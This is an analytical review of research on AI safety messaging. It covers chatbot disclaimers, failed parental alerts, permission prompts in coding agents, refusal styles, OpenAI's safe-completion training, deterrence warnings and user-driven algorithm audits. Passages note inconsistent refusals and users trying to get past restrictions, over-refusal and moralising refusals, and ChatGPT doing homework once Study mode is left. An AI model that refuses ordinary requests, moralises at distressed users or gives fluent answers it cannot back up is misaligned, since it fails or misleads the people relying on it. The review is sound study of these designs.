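The communication–human information processing model, or C-HIP, describes the stages between an organisation issuing a warning and the change in behaviour the warning is supposed to produce. In *Preface to the Special Issue*, Mayhorn and Wogalter divide the model into how the message travels and how the receiver processes it. A block at any stage keeps the message from reaching the later ones. An earlier version, which Wogalter et al. (2002) reproduce, went straight from the channel to the receiver's attention. The later version adds delivery between them, which matters because a message can be sent and never arrive.

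The right-hand column below applies the model to the standing line in a chat window. Its entries are predictions, not findings.

| Stage | What has to happen | Where "can make mistakes" may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Somebody credible issues the warning | The same company advertises the chatbot as highly capable |
| Channel | The medium suits the message | Someone who talks to the chatbot by voice may never see the text |
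| Delivery | The warning reaches the person at risk | A user can paste the answer into an email without the line |
| Attention | The person notices the warning and keeps looking long enough to take it in | The line sits apart from the answer and never changes |
| Comprehension | The person understands and remembers it | The words are easy, but they do not indicate which mistakes are likely |
| Beliefs | The person accepts that it applies to them | A long run of good answers seems to contradict it |
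| Motivation | Acting on it seems worth the effort | Checking takes time, and nothing marks this answer as risky |
| Behaviour | The person takes the safe action | Advice to check important information does not explain how |

If 80% of the people who reach each of the last five stages get through it, only about 33% (0.8⁵) do what the warning recommends. The model also includes influences outside the warning, such as poor lighting, other people nearby and the receiver's characteristics.

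### Alerts that did not arrive

Some safety cues are meant for someone other than the user. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's ChatGPT account and says it will notify the parents in certain high-risk situations, including conversations about suicide or self-harm. It added eating disorders to these situations when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test of these alerts. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, linked each to a parent account, and played four fictional teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

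Four alerts did arrive in a separate set of tests, in which testers sent hundreds of prompts through two accounts over several weeks. On the account tested before the August launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. Both alerts on the later account arrived within an hour of the tests on those topics. Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts seem to depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious a particular conversation is.

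That explanation is plausible, but the accounts differed in other ways. The new accounts were free, while those that produced alerts were paid. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, but the report does not give the number in each group. Whatever the cause, the results show that a parent with a newly linked account cannot count on an alert after a first disclosure.

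This kind of failure is hard to notice because parents also receive no alert when nothing is wrong. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the findings. The alerts that did arrive left out the time of the conversation, which makes them harder to act on.

### What people do with browser warnings

Far more evidence on computer warnings comes from web browsers than from chatbots. A browser may block a page because the site is on a list of malicious sites, or because it cannot verify that the connection is private. In the second case, it shows an SSL warning, named after the technology that secures the connection. Early laboratory studies suggested that people ignored most of these messages.

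Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to real users in May and June 2013. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and roughly a fifth of Chrome's. For SSL warnings, the rates were 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Most people therefore heeded most kinds of warning, and laboratory studies had probably made users look more careless than they were. In one earlier experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

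All of these warnings filled the page and stopped the user. Warnings and indicators that don't interrupt the user have done much worse. Akhawe and Felt describe an eye-tracking study in which none of the 16 participants looked at the browser's padlock icon while browsing normally. In another experiment, researchers sent 60 people fake shopping emails that linked to fraudulent sites. Nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning was fooled, compared with 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and 90% of those who saw its passive one. A chatbot's permanent disclaimer resembles the padlock, while a pop-up before a risky action, like the one Meta added to its AI app, is closer to the full-page warning.

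Redesigning a warning that already interrupts people can still make them much more likely to heed it. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced the technical language in Chrome's SSL warning with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They made the button leading back to safety bright blue and moved the option to proceed to a grey link that appeared only after users clicked "Advanced". After Google released the new warning, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

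The new warning was mainly intended to help people understand the danger, but it failed to do so. Across 7,537 responses to short surveys, comprehension stayed low for the new text and for the warnings of other browsers. People acted more safely without understanding why, which does not fit well with a model that puts comprehension before behaviour. A prominent button can evidently make up for a poorly understood message. A chat window has no equivalent button, because the safe response to a doubtful answer is to check it, and how to do that depends on the question.

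### Habituation

Habituation means paying less attention to a cue after seeing it many times. Akhawe and Felt found signs of it in Chrome, where users clicked through the most common type of SSL error more often and more quickly than rarer types. They clicked through 81.8% of the common errors and 57.4% of the expired-certificate errors. However, the two messages described different problems, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

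Brain scans provide more direct evidence that people get used to warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later exposures. The drop was smaller when the warning's appearance kept changing.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether behaviour changes too. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked Android apps from a shop that the researchers secretly ran. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. Among students whose permission warning always looked the same, the share of forbidden apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. It fell only to 76% among those whose warning kept changing.

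The students had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions before they started, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the decline. Their responses recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings, which supports the prediction that people respond less over time to a constant cue. Users get no such break from a line that is always in the chat window. Changing the line's colour every week might slow the decline.

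### A disclaimer, highlighting and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people more careful with a chatbot's advice. They recruited 400 US adults online and gave each two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o chosen at random from good and bad versions, and answered again.

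One group saw the advice as it was. For the others, the researchers changed it in one of three ways:

- **Disclaimer.** Each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.
- **Uncertainty highlighting.** Red marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and pink marked those with a somewhat higher one.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice contained the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so participants had to work it out.

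Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice, because only then did the person have to choose between them. They then divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice that they followed. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often, and a higher one means that they could tell the two apart to some extent. These are the results for the LSAT questions:

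| Added to the advice | Bad advice followed | Good advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 34% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 38% | 48% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced overreliance, but people also appeared to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). None of the three interventions significantly changed how many LSAT questions people got right.

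The disclaimer's success is weak evidence that a permanent disclaimer in a chat window works. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the control group's in twelve tests, across the two tasks and several definitions of reliance, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be chance. The disclaimer had no significant effect on the ratio in the counting task. It also appeared directly after the advice, and participants saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep its effect in long-term use.

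In the counting task, no change to the advice improved the ratio. The implicit answer made participants do a final calculation, and many kept their own estimate. When the researchers counted any move towards the advice as reliance, the share of bad advice that people followed fell from 85% to 57%, but the share of good advice that they rejected rose from 9% to 33%. General caution has the same drawback in the reliance example from the previous section.

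Highlighting may have failed because the probability a model assigns to a word doesn't reliably show whether the claim is true. A word can get a low probability because several synonyms would fit, even if the claim is certain, and a false number can get a high one. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. Across all groups, people's confidence in their LSAT answers rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one.

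Other tests of general warnings are no more encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a countermeasure focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but AI-generated misinformation influenced them just as much. In C-HIP's terms, the message changed people's beliefs but not how they responded to a particular claim.

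### Medical disclaimers

A disclaimer inside an answer is harder to miss than one at the edge of the screen, but chatbots now rarely include one when people ask about their health. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images, including mammograms and chest X-rays. The share of answers to the health questions that included a disclaimer fell from over 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025). Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports the researchers' warning that without disclaimers, users may overestimate how reliable the answers are.

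Another audit seems to contradict this. In July 2025, Reis and colleagues gave four models 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% recommended seeing a medical professional.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each audit counted. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements that the AI was not qualified to give medical guidance. Advice to see a doctor did not count, according to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*. Reis and colleagues placed both kinds of statement on a single five-point scale and recorded only the highest category in each answer, so an answer saying "see a doctor today" scored highly whether or not it also mentioned the model's limits. Both audits could be right if chatbots stopped describing their limitations but kept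 referring people to doctors.

The referral is probably the more useful of the two for a patient, because it names an action. The models also recommended care more urgently when symptoms were more serious, as a good warning should. But three of the four models gave explicit or urgent referrals in 88 to 89% of their answers, even though the raters had judged online advice sufficient as a first step in about a third of the cases. Patients who get this advice for every minor rash may start to skip over it.

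Studies differ on how often models add disclaimers to answers about medical images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on questions about low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers about images. Three leading models gave none with images, though each had only five such questions. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, the share of answers about hip X-rays that included a disclaimer ranged from 60.0% to 96.9% across models. The rates depend on the model and the task, and perhaps on how the researchers worded the questions.

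A disclaimer is also more useful if it appears mainly on risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked for this pattern using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would have been little help to a user trying to spot harmful answers.

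Companies also control how prominent a warning is. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory criticised Google for playing down warnings on the AI-generated medical advice above its search results. But none of these audits measured whether patients who were shown a disclaimer made better decisions than those who weren't, so the harm from losing disclaimers is uncertain.

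### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws now require disclaimers that a chatbot is not human. A New York law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell users this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires such a notice wherever a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human. Users known to be minors must also receive a reminder every three hours, along with a suggestion to take a break.

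As mentioned earlier, describing language models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them, so these messages, which stress the opposite, might also affect people's beliefs. A reminder could help someone who has talked to a character for hours and started to treat its affection as real.

But many users already know that they are talking to software and become attached anyway. In Common Sense Media's test, a tester posing as a teenager told ChatGPT that it had to substitute for a real person because nobody else was there for her. A real user in that position would learn nothing from a reminder that ChatGPT is an AI, and might take it as a rejection. The rest of the conversation can also contradict the reminder. ChatGPT for Teens reminds users that it is an AI tool, but the testers found that it still talked like a friend when they treated it as a person.

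A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for half an hour every night may never reach the reminder that repeats every three hours. To find out whether the reminders help, researchers would have to assign them at random and measure users' loneliness and distress as well as their beliefs about the chatbot, because a user could correctly answer that it is a machine and still feel worse.

### Making people do some of the work

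Cognitive forcing requires users to think before they get an answer, rather than just telling them to think. The approach is older than today's chatbots. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on people making nutrition decisions with AI suggestions. It reduced overreliance, but people tended to like the more effective designs less.

Chen and Gero (2026) adapted the idea to conversation in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. They built six chat interfaces that each added friction to every exchange. Twenty-four people used all six, as well as an ordinary ChatGPT interface and a blank page with no AI, to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. After each paragraph, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. The average rating was 2.00 with ordinary ChatGPT.

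| Interface | What it did | Rise in ownership over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Required prompts of at least 20 words and returned about half as much text | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Gave one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Hid the reply again after 15 seconds | 1.21 |
| User Echo | Asked users to draft their own answer first | 1.04 |
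| Hold Reveal | Showed the reply only while users held down four keys | 1.00 |

All six also increased workload and took longer. The average paragraph took 3.15 minutes with ordinary ChatGPT and about twice as long with Think Multiplier. Writing a short paragraph without AI was faster on average than using any of the six, and it also produced the strongest sense of ownership.

The effects on memory varied more between interfaces. After an interview and a set of arithmetic problems, participants tried to recall what they had written. They scored 0.38 out of 1 for paragraphs written with ChatGPT and 0.88 for those written alone. Every interface except User Echo significantly improved recall. Only Elenchus and Less is More also helped participants pick out their own sentence from three alternatives. Chen and Gero suggest that these two left participants to assemble the text themselves, while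 User Echo supplied fairly complete prose once they had contributed an idea.

A participant who already had an argument and wanted supporting facts found Elenchus's constant questions frustrating. Others met Think Multiplier's length requirement without doing any more thinking. One padded prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the model had already written.

The experiment measured involvement, not whether people noticed false statements. Someone can remember a paragraph well and feel that it is theirs even if it contains an error. The sample was also small, and an hour in a study gives little idea of whether people would leave such features on at home.

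Products have so far made this kind of friction easy to escape. ChatGPT's Study mode replaces answers with hints and questions, and parents can set hours during which a teenager's new chats start in it. Common Sense Media found that a teenager could leave the mode with one small edit, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. In 80 runs with Study mode off, a reminder suggesting it appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT did the homework in every run. The testers were trying to get the homework done, so these figures don't show how many real students would take the suggestion.

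### Permission prompts in coding agents

Friction matters more when an AI system can act. Coding agents edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and many agents ask for permission before steps that could do damage. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these permission requests.

That figure is consistent with habituation, but also with careful review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. One user reads everything and rejects those ten along with 60 harmless steps they don't want. Another barely looks and rejects 70 at random. Both approve 93% of the requests, but the second user will on average stop fewer than one of the dangerous ones. Readers could tell these users apart only if a company published how often people approve requests they should reject, which the Android experiment measured.

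Requiring more clicks to get past a warning may not help much. Chrome users continued past warnings about malicious sites more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide when the warning appears and then click whatever is necessary. Felt and colleagues later found that extra steps in browser warnings could help, but they put the improvement at only 2 to 15%, depending on the step.

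In another analysis from 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had probably switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This can catch a mistake in a draft program, but it may be too late to save a deleted file.

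## Experiments on refusals and messages that deter misuse

A user who sees a warning can still go ahead, but a user who gets a refusal has to reword the request, look elsewhere or give up. A refusal is also a signifier, because it shows where a limit lies. If the chatbot grants a similar request the next day, the user learns that the limit may change. Refusals might therefore help people discover which abilities the chatbot has.

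### Do refusals reveal what they withhold?

For refusals to increase misuse in this way, five things have to be true:

1. Users take a refusal to mean that the chatbot could do the task but won't.
2. They did not already know that it could.
3. The limit is inconsistent enough for users to notice.
4. Some of them try again who would otherwise have lost interest.
5. Some of those attempts succeed and lead to harm.

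The wording of most refusals implies that the model is able to do the task. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses by whether the model did the task, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it worded the refusal, for instance with an apology, a criticism or a safer alternative. Models declined 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules, and only 1% claimed that the model lacked the ability.

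A user who is told that a request is unethical will probably assume that the model could have fulfilled it. This assumption can be wrong, because a small model may give a moral reason for declining a task it would have done badly anyway. Li and colleagues examined only the replies, so their results don't show how often users make this assumption.

The refusal may also reveal less than it seems to, because the person who receives it has already thought of the request and learns only that the model might be able to fulfil it. It reveals more if that person posts it online, where people who had never thought of the request can read it.

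There is much better evidence that the limits are inconsistent. In the study by Li and colleagues, models at least partly fulfilled 8% to 38% of harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two differently worded requests for the same information. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other. Models also treat harmless requests inconsistently. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that four small models refused such requests more often when the user claimed legal authority, and that the effect was much weaker in German than in French. But researchers find these differences by comparing the results of many requests, so a user who sends one request and is refused doesn't see them.

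The weakest premise is that refusals make people try again. Li and colleagues did not test whether users negotiate after a refusal. The copied prompts in WildChat show that people tried to get past a chatbot's restrictions, but not that a refusal had prompted them. Refusals may just as easily deter people. A company could test this by randomly assigning users different styles of refusal and counting how many in each group made further prohibited requests over the following weeks.

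### How people rate different refusals

Experiments so far have mostly measured how people feel about the refusals they receive. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 US adults rate eight replies each. The requests were neutral, such as how vaccines work, and the researchers supplied a motive for each one. For the vaccine request, they told some participants to imagine being medical students with an assignment and others to imagine writing a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, and each either answered fully or declined in one of four ways.

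The table shows how much the average rating for each kind of refusal differed from the average for a full answer, on a seven-point scale. "Perceived compliance" is how fully participants thought the chatbot had done what they asked.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Perceived compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −4.18 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −3.39 |
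| Refusal with an offer of related information | −2.74 | +2.27 | −3.13 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | +1.11 | −1.34 |

Partial compliance means giving general information but withholding the details that would enable harm. It cut the negative effect of a flat refusal by more than half on all seven measures of how people judged the reply.

One reason may be that participants often did not recognise partial compliance as a refusal, as the last column shows. Zheng and colleagues had designed these replies to be vague without admitting that anything was missing, yet participants rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. Such a reply removes the signifier, so a person with bad intentions gets no sign of a limit to test, but an honest user may conclude that the chatbot knows nothing more and stop looking.

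The motive made little difference, explaining at most 2.3% of the variation in any rating. Zheng and colleagues also report that participants with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals, but their regression does not support this. In their design, refusing someone with a harmless motive always counted as a misaligned response, which lowers predicted satisfaction by a further 0.80 points. With that included, predicted satisfaction after a flat refusal is about 0.7 points higher for malicious motives than for harmless ones. After partial compliance, it is about the same for both.

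These results are weak evidence about people who really intend harm. The participants were playing roles, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in them. The researchers had also screened every reply for harmful content, so even the full answers contained nothing dangerous. Most importantly, the experiment measured perceptions of a single reply, not later misuse. Someone could find a partial answer pleasant and still be as determined to cause harm. Reactions may also build up over a conversation, and *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) takes this view of refusals in mental health support.

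An earlier pair of studies also found that people dislike curt refusals. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal. The first study covered requests beyond a model's technical ability, and the second covered requests that its policies restricted. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked replies that diverted them to something else.

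Chatbots' refusals have become less curt but not gentler. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. Across all 16 models, 39% of refusals included some safer help. Many also criticised the request, including about 40% of those in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) likewise found that refusals that open with an apology tend to moralise afterwards. Such criticism may make a user in distress feel ashamed and stop asking for help, though neither analysis measured users' reactions.

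### Safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle potentially harmful requests. Its earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the user's request. This works badly for dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, because the model often cannot identify who is asking. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a method called safe completions, which judges the model's answer instead. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving only general guidance, and refusing with a reason and some alternatives. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give.

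During the later stage of training, each answer earns a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Take a dual-use question about computer security, with invented scores. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy might be perfectly helpful (*h* = 1), but it earns nothing because *s* = 0. A bare refusal is safe but almost useless, so it might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation that points to proper training might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the model learns to prefer it. A good refusal can also score well, because *h* counts useful alternatives as well as direct answers.

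Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In the most controlled comparison, two models differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, was about as safe on openly malicious ones, and was more helpful when its answers were safe. Its failures were also less severe. This is good evidence about the answers, but the prompts came from past conversations, so the test could not show what users would have typed next.

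Safe completions resemble the partial compliance that participants preferred, but in the example that Yuan and colleagues publish, GPT-5 specifies which details it is withholding before it offers other help. Honest users then know to look elsewhere for the rest, but everyone can see the limit. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Warnings to people seeking prohibited material

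Criminologists have measured what people do after seeing a message that tells them to stop. In three trials, researchers in Australia ran a fake men's fitness website with advertisements for fake pornography sites. They randomly sent visitors who clicked on an advertisement either straight to the pornography site's landing page or to a full-screen warning first. They then counted how many clicked "enter", which led to a maintenance notice rather than pornography.

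For legal and ethical reasons, two of the trials used "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look young, as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings about harm to viewers, harm to the people shown, police tracing and possible illegality. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a deterrent warning with therapeutic messages like those charities use to encourage people to seek help. Another trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), advertised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman, and warned some visitors that sharing such images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

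| Trial | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48–62%, depending on the message |
| 2022 | 528 | 60% | 43% (text), 38% (text and animation) |
| 2024 | 474 | about 75% | 35–47%, depending on the message |

The participants did not know they were in an experiment, so their choices are more realistic than those of people pretending to have a motive. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department programme that reviews crime prevention, rates the warnings as effective, based on the first two trials.

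Part of the effect may come from friction, because only people who got a warning had to get past an extra screen. The wording probably matters as well. In the 2021 trial, the messages about police tracing and illegality worked best, although every message filled the screen in the same way. But the groups were small, so some of the difference between messages could be due to chance. The therapeutic messages in the 2024 trial also reduced attempts, which suggests that a warning can work without threatening punishment.

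In the 2022 trial, 98 of the 177 people who saw the text warning continued to the landing page, and 76 of those (78%) tried to enter. Of the 96 unwarned people who reached the same page, 61 (64%) tried to enter. The warning seems to have deterred the less committed people and had little effect on the rest. None of the trials followed people afterwards, so it is unknown whether some of those who turned back looked for similar material elsewhere.

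### The reThink chatbot

A much larger project used such messages on a real website. From early 2021, people in the UK who searched the pornography site Pornhub for terms associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning. In March 2022, the project added a chatbot, reThink, which directed these users to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. The chatbot used scripted replies, not a language model. The Internet Watch Foundation, which developed reThink, says the site's list contains more than 28,000 banned terms.

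Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) report in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that the reThink chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times by August 2023. It led to 1,656 requests for more information (roughly one per 1,700 appearances), 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and about 68 calls or chats. Still, getting a few dozen people to seek help with an interest in child abuse images may justify the message, since it costs so little to show.

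The evidence that it deterred searches is mixed. Almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one, which Scanlan and colleagues interpret as people stopping. But some people would have made only one such search anyway, and the study had no unwarned group for comparison. The records were also of browser sessions, so the same person could appear several times. In 5,637 of about 2.2 million sessions, people continued these searches despite repeated warnings.

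The share of searches that triggered a warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021, before the chatbot, to 0.080% in July 2022. It was 0.088% in July 2023, when the researchers had switched the chatbot off and left only the warning. This suggests that the chatbot helped a little, but other changes over those years could also explain the pattern. After the chatbot returned in August 2023, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate in the original warning-only period. The effect of the warning itself is even harder to judge because Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before it appeared.

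### From pornography sites to chatbots

In all three trials, a clear message at the moment of decision reduced attempts, which makes it less likely that telling people about a limit generally encourages them to test it. The effect could be weaker in chatbots, because a person who reads a refusal still has an empty text box and can try again within seconds, unlike someone who has left a landing page. People who use a chatbot every day may also see many refusals and could become habituated to them, as they do to other warnings.

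The purpose of a request is also less clear. Somebody who asks a chatbot how a poison works may be a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner, and a warning about the police would needlessly alarm the first two. The results should apply best to requests that almost nobody makes for a legitimate purpose, such as those for sexual images of children. In those cases, a chatbot could refuse, state the law and link to a support service.

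Some already do part of this. Li and colleagues quote a refusal in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave the number of a Stop It Now helpline to a user looking for such material. They worry that replies like this treat the user as mentally ill and may provoke an argument. The 2024 trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its therapeutic messages reduced attempts by people who had not asked for help. But the trial involved no conversation, so it could not show how users would reply to such messages.

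### Hiding, refusing or removing a capability

A company that does not want people to use a capability can not advertise it, train the model to refuse, or keep the model from learning it, and these measures work on different people.

Leaving a capability unadvertised works only until somebody posts a prompt for it. It also gives no sign of disapproval, so people who find the capability may reasonably think the company allows it.

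A refusal reaches everyone whose request the model recognises as prohibited, whether or not they learned of the capability from the interface. It also shows disapproval, which may deter people who are only curious. The company can vary refusals between versions, so that a hospital's chatbot discusses drug doses that the public one won't. But the model keeps the capability, so the protection depends on it refusing every time. If a model refuses 99% of 10,000 harmful requests, it still answers 100. Stricter refusals would reduce that number, but they would also turn away more people with good reasons for asking.

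Removing a capability from a model does not depend on users noticing or obeying anything, but the removal can be incomplete. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, so removing much more hacking ability would probably make the model worse at programming. Removal also takes the ability away from people who test their own systems for weaknesses.

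A model that has lost a capability may still attempt the task when asked. The user then gets a fluent answer that doesn't work. This false affordance can itself be dangerous, for example if the question was about handling a toxic chemical. The safest reply would be a plain statement that the model cannot do the task.

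## Studies of people who look for failures

People who look for a system's failures include ordinary users who suspect that it treats them unfairly, hobbyists who enjoy making it misbehave, and employees who test it for a living. Researchers who interview and observe them can learn how a vague suspicion becomes a documented finding, a process that is rarely visible in usage logs.

### An audit that began with a cropped photograph

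In an algorithm audit, someone sends many inputs to a system and infers from the outputs how it behaves. Experts run most audits, but in 2021 Shen, DeVos and other researchers introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for cases in which ordinary people audit the systems they use. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) describes one such audit, which began on Twitter on 18 September 2020.

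Twitter's software cropped photographs into previews of a uniform size. Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague and noticed that the preview showed his own face. The preview still showed his face when he changed the order and orientation of the images, which suggested that the software favoured lighter skin.

Other users then ran their own tests. Some made pictures with Barack Obama at one end, Mitch McConnell at the other and a large white space between them, so that the preview could show only one face. McConnell appeared whichever man was on top, which showed that position alone did not explain the result. Differences between the two portraits, such as lighting, could still have explained it, so users also needed to test other pairs of faces.

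The press covered the story, and on 1 October Twitter apologised and explained that the software picked the area people were most likely to look at. Twitter removed the algorithm in May 2021. Later that year, it published the code and held a competition to find further biases.

Twitter's interface made this audit unusually easy because anyone could run a test by posting a picture, and the result appeared in public. Only the user sees a chatbot's reply, and the same prompt may produce a different reply for someone else, so other people can't check a screenshot as easily.

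Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about this audit and three others. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that showed people the often offensive labels that image-recognition software gave their photographs. Portrait AI was an app that often made people of other races look white when it redrew them as paintings. Apple Card often gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives. The researchers coded 1,800 tweets by hand, trained a classifier to label the rest, and identified five roles that a tweet could play:

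- **Hypothesising:** suggesting why the system behaves as it does
- **Evidence collection:** supporting or challenging somebody's hypothesis
- **Amplification:** passing information to more people
- **Contextualisation:** relating the problem to wider social or technical issues
- **Escalation:** expressing anger or another emotional reaction

Li and colleagues conclude that amplification and escalation seem especially important for getting companies and authorities to respond. Their sample is weak evidence for this because they chose four prominent cases, at least three of which led to some change. It leaves out audits that attracted little attention, so it can't show how often complaints fail despite publicity or succeed without it.

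### Where suspicions come from

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how people think of things to test. They had 23 people think aloud while looking for harmful results in Google Images, then asked them to keep a 14-day diary of problems with any online system. Participants submitted 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Some later discussed a selection of the reports in groups.

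Many ideas came from personal experience. A computer science student expected pictures of computer scientists to show mostly men, and another participant searched for "maid" because of a film about Black domestic workers. Other ideas came from the interface. One participant spotted an exception in the grid of wedding pictures and then noticed that nearly all the others were Western. Another typed "nagging" and saw "wife" appear repeatedly among the suggested searches. A chat window usually shows one answer at a time, so a user may have to ask the same thing many times before seeing a pattern.

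Participants who noticed a pattern did not always know or agree whether it was harmful. One thought that the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while many others saw too little diversity. Ten participants said it was hard to know whether a bias was present. DeVos and colleagues had encouraged participants to submit reports even when they were unsure, and only 77 of the 160 reports described a problem as both algorithmic and harmful. Some participants treated search results as evidence about the world. One saw mostly women in a set of pictures and concluded that women dominated that field, which is the kind of mistaken inference that makes biased results harmful.

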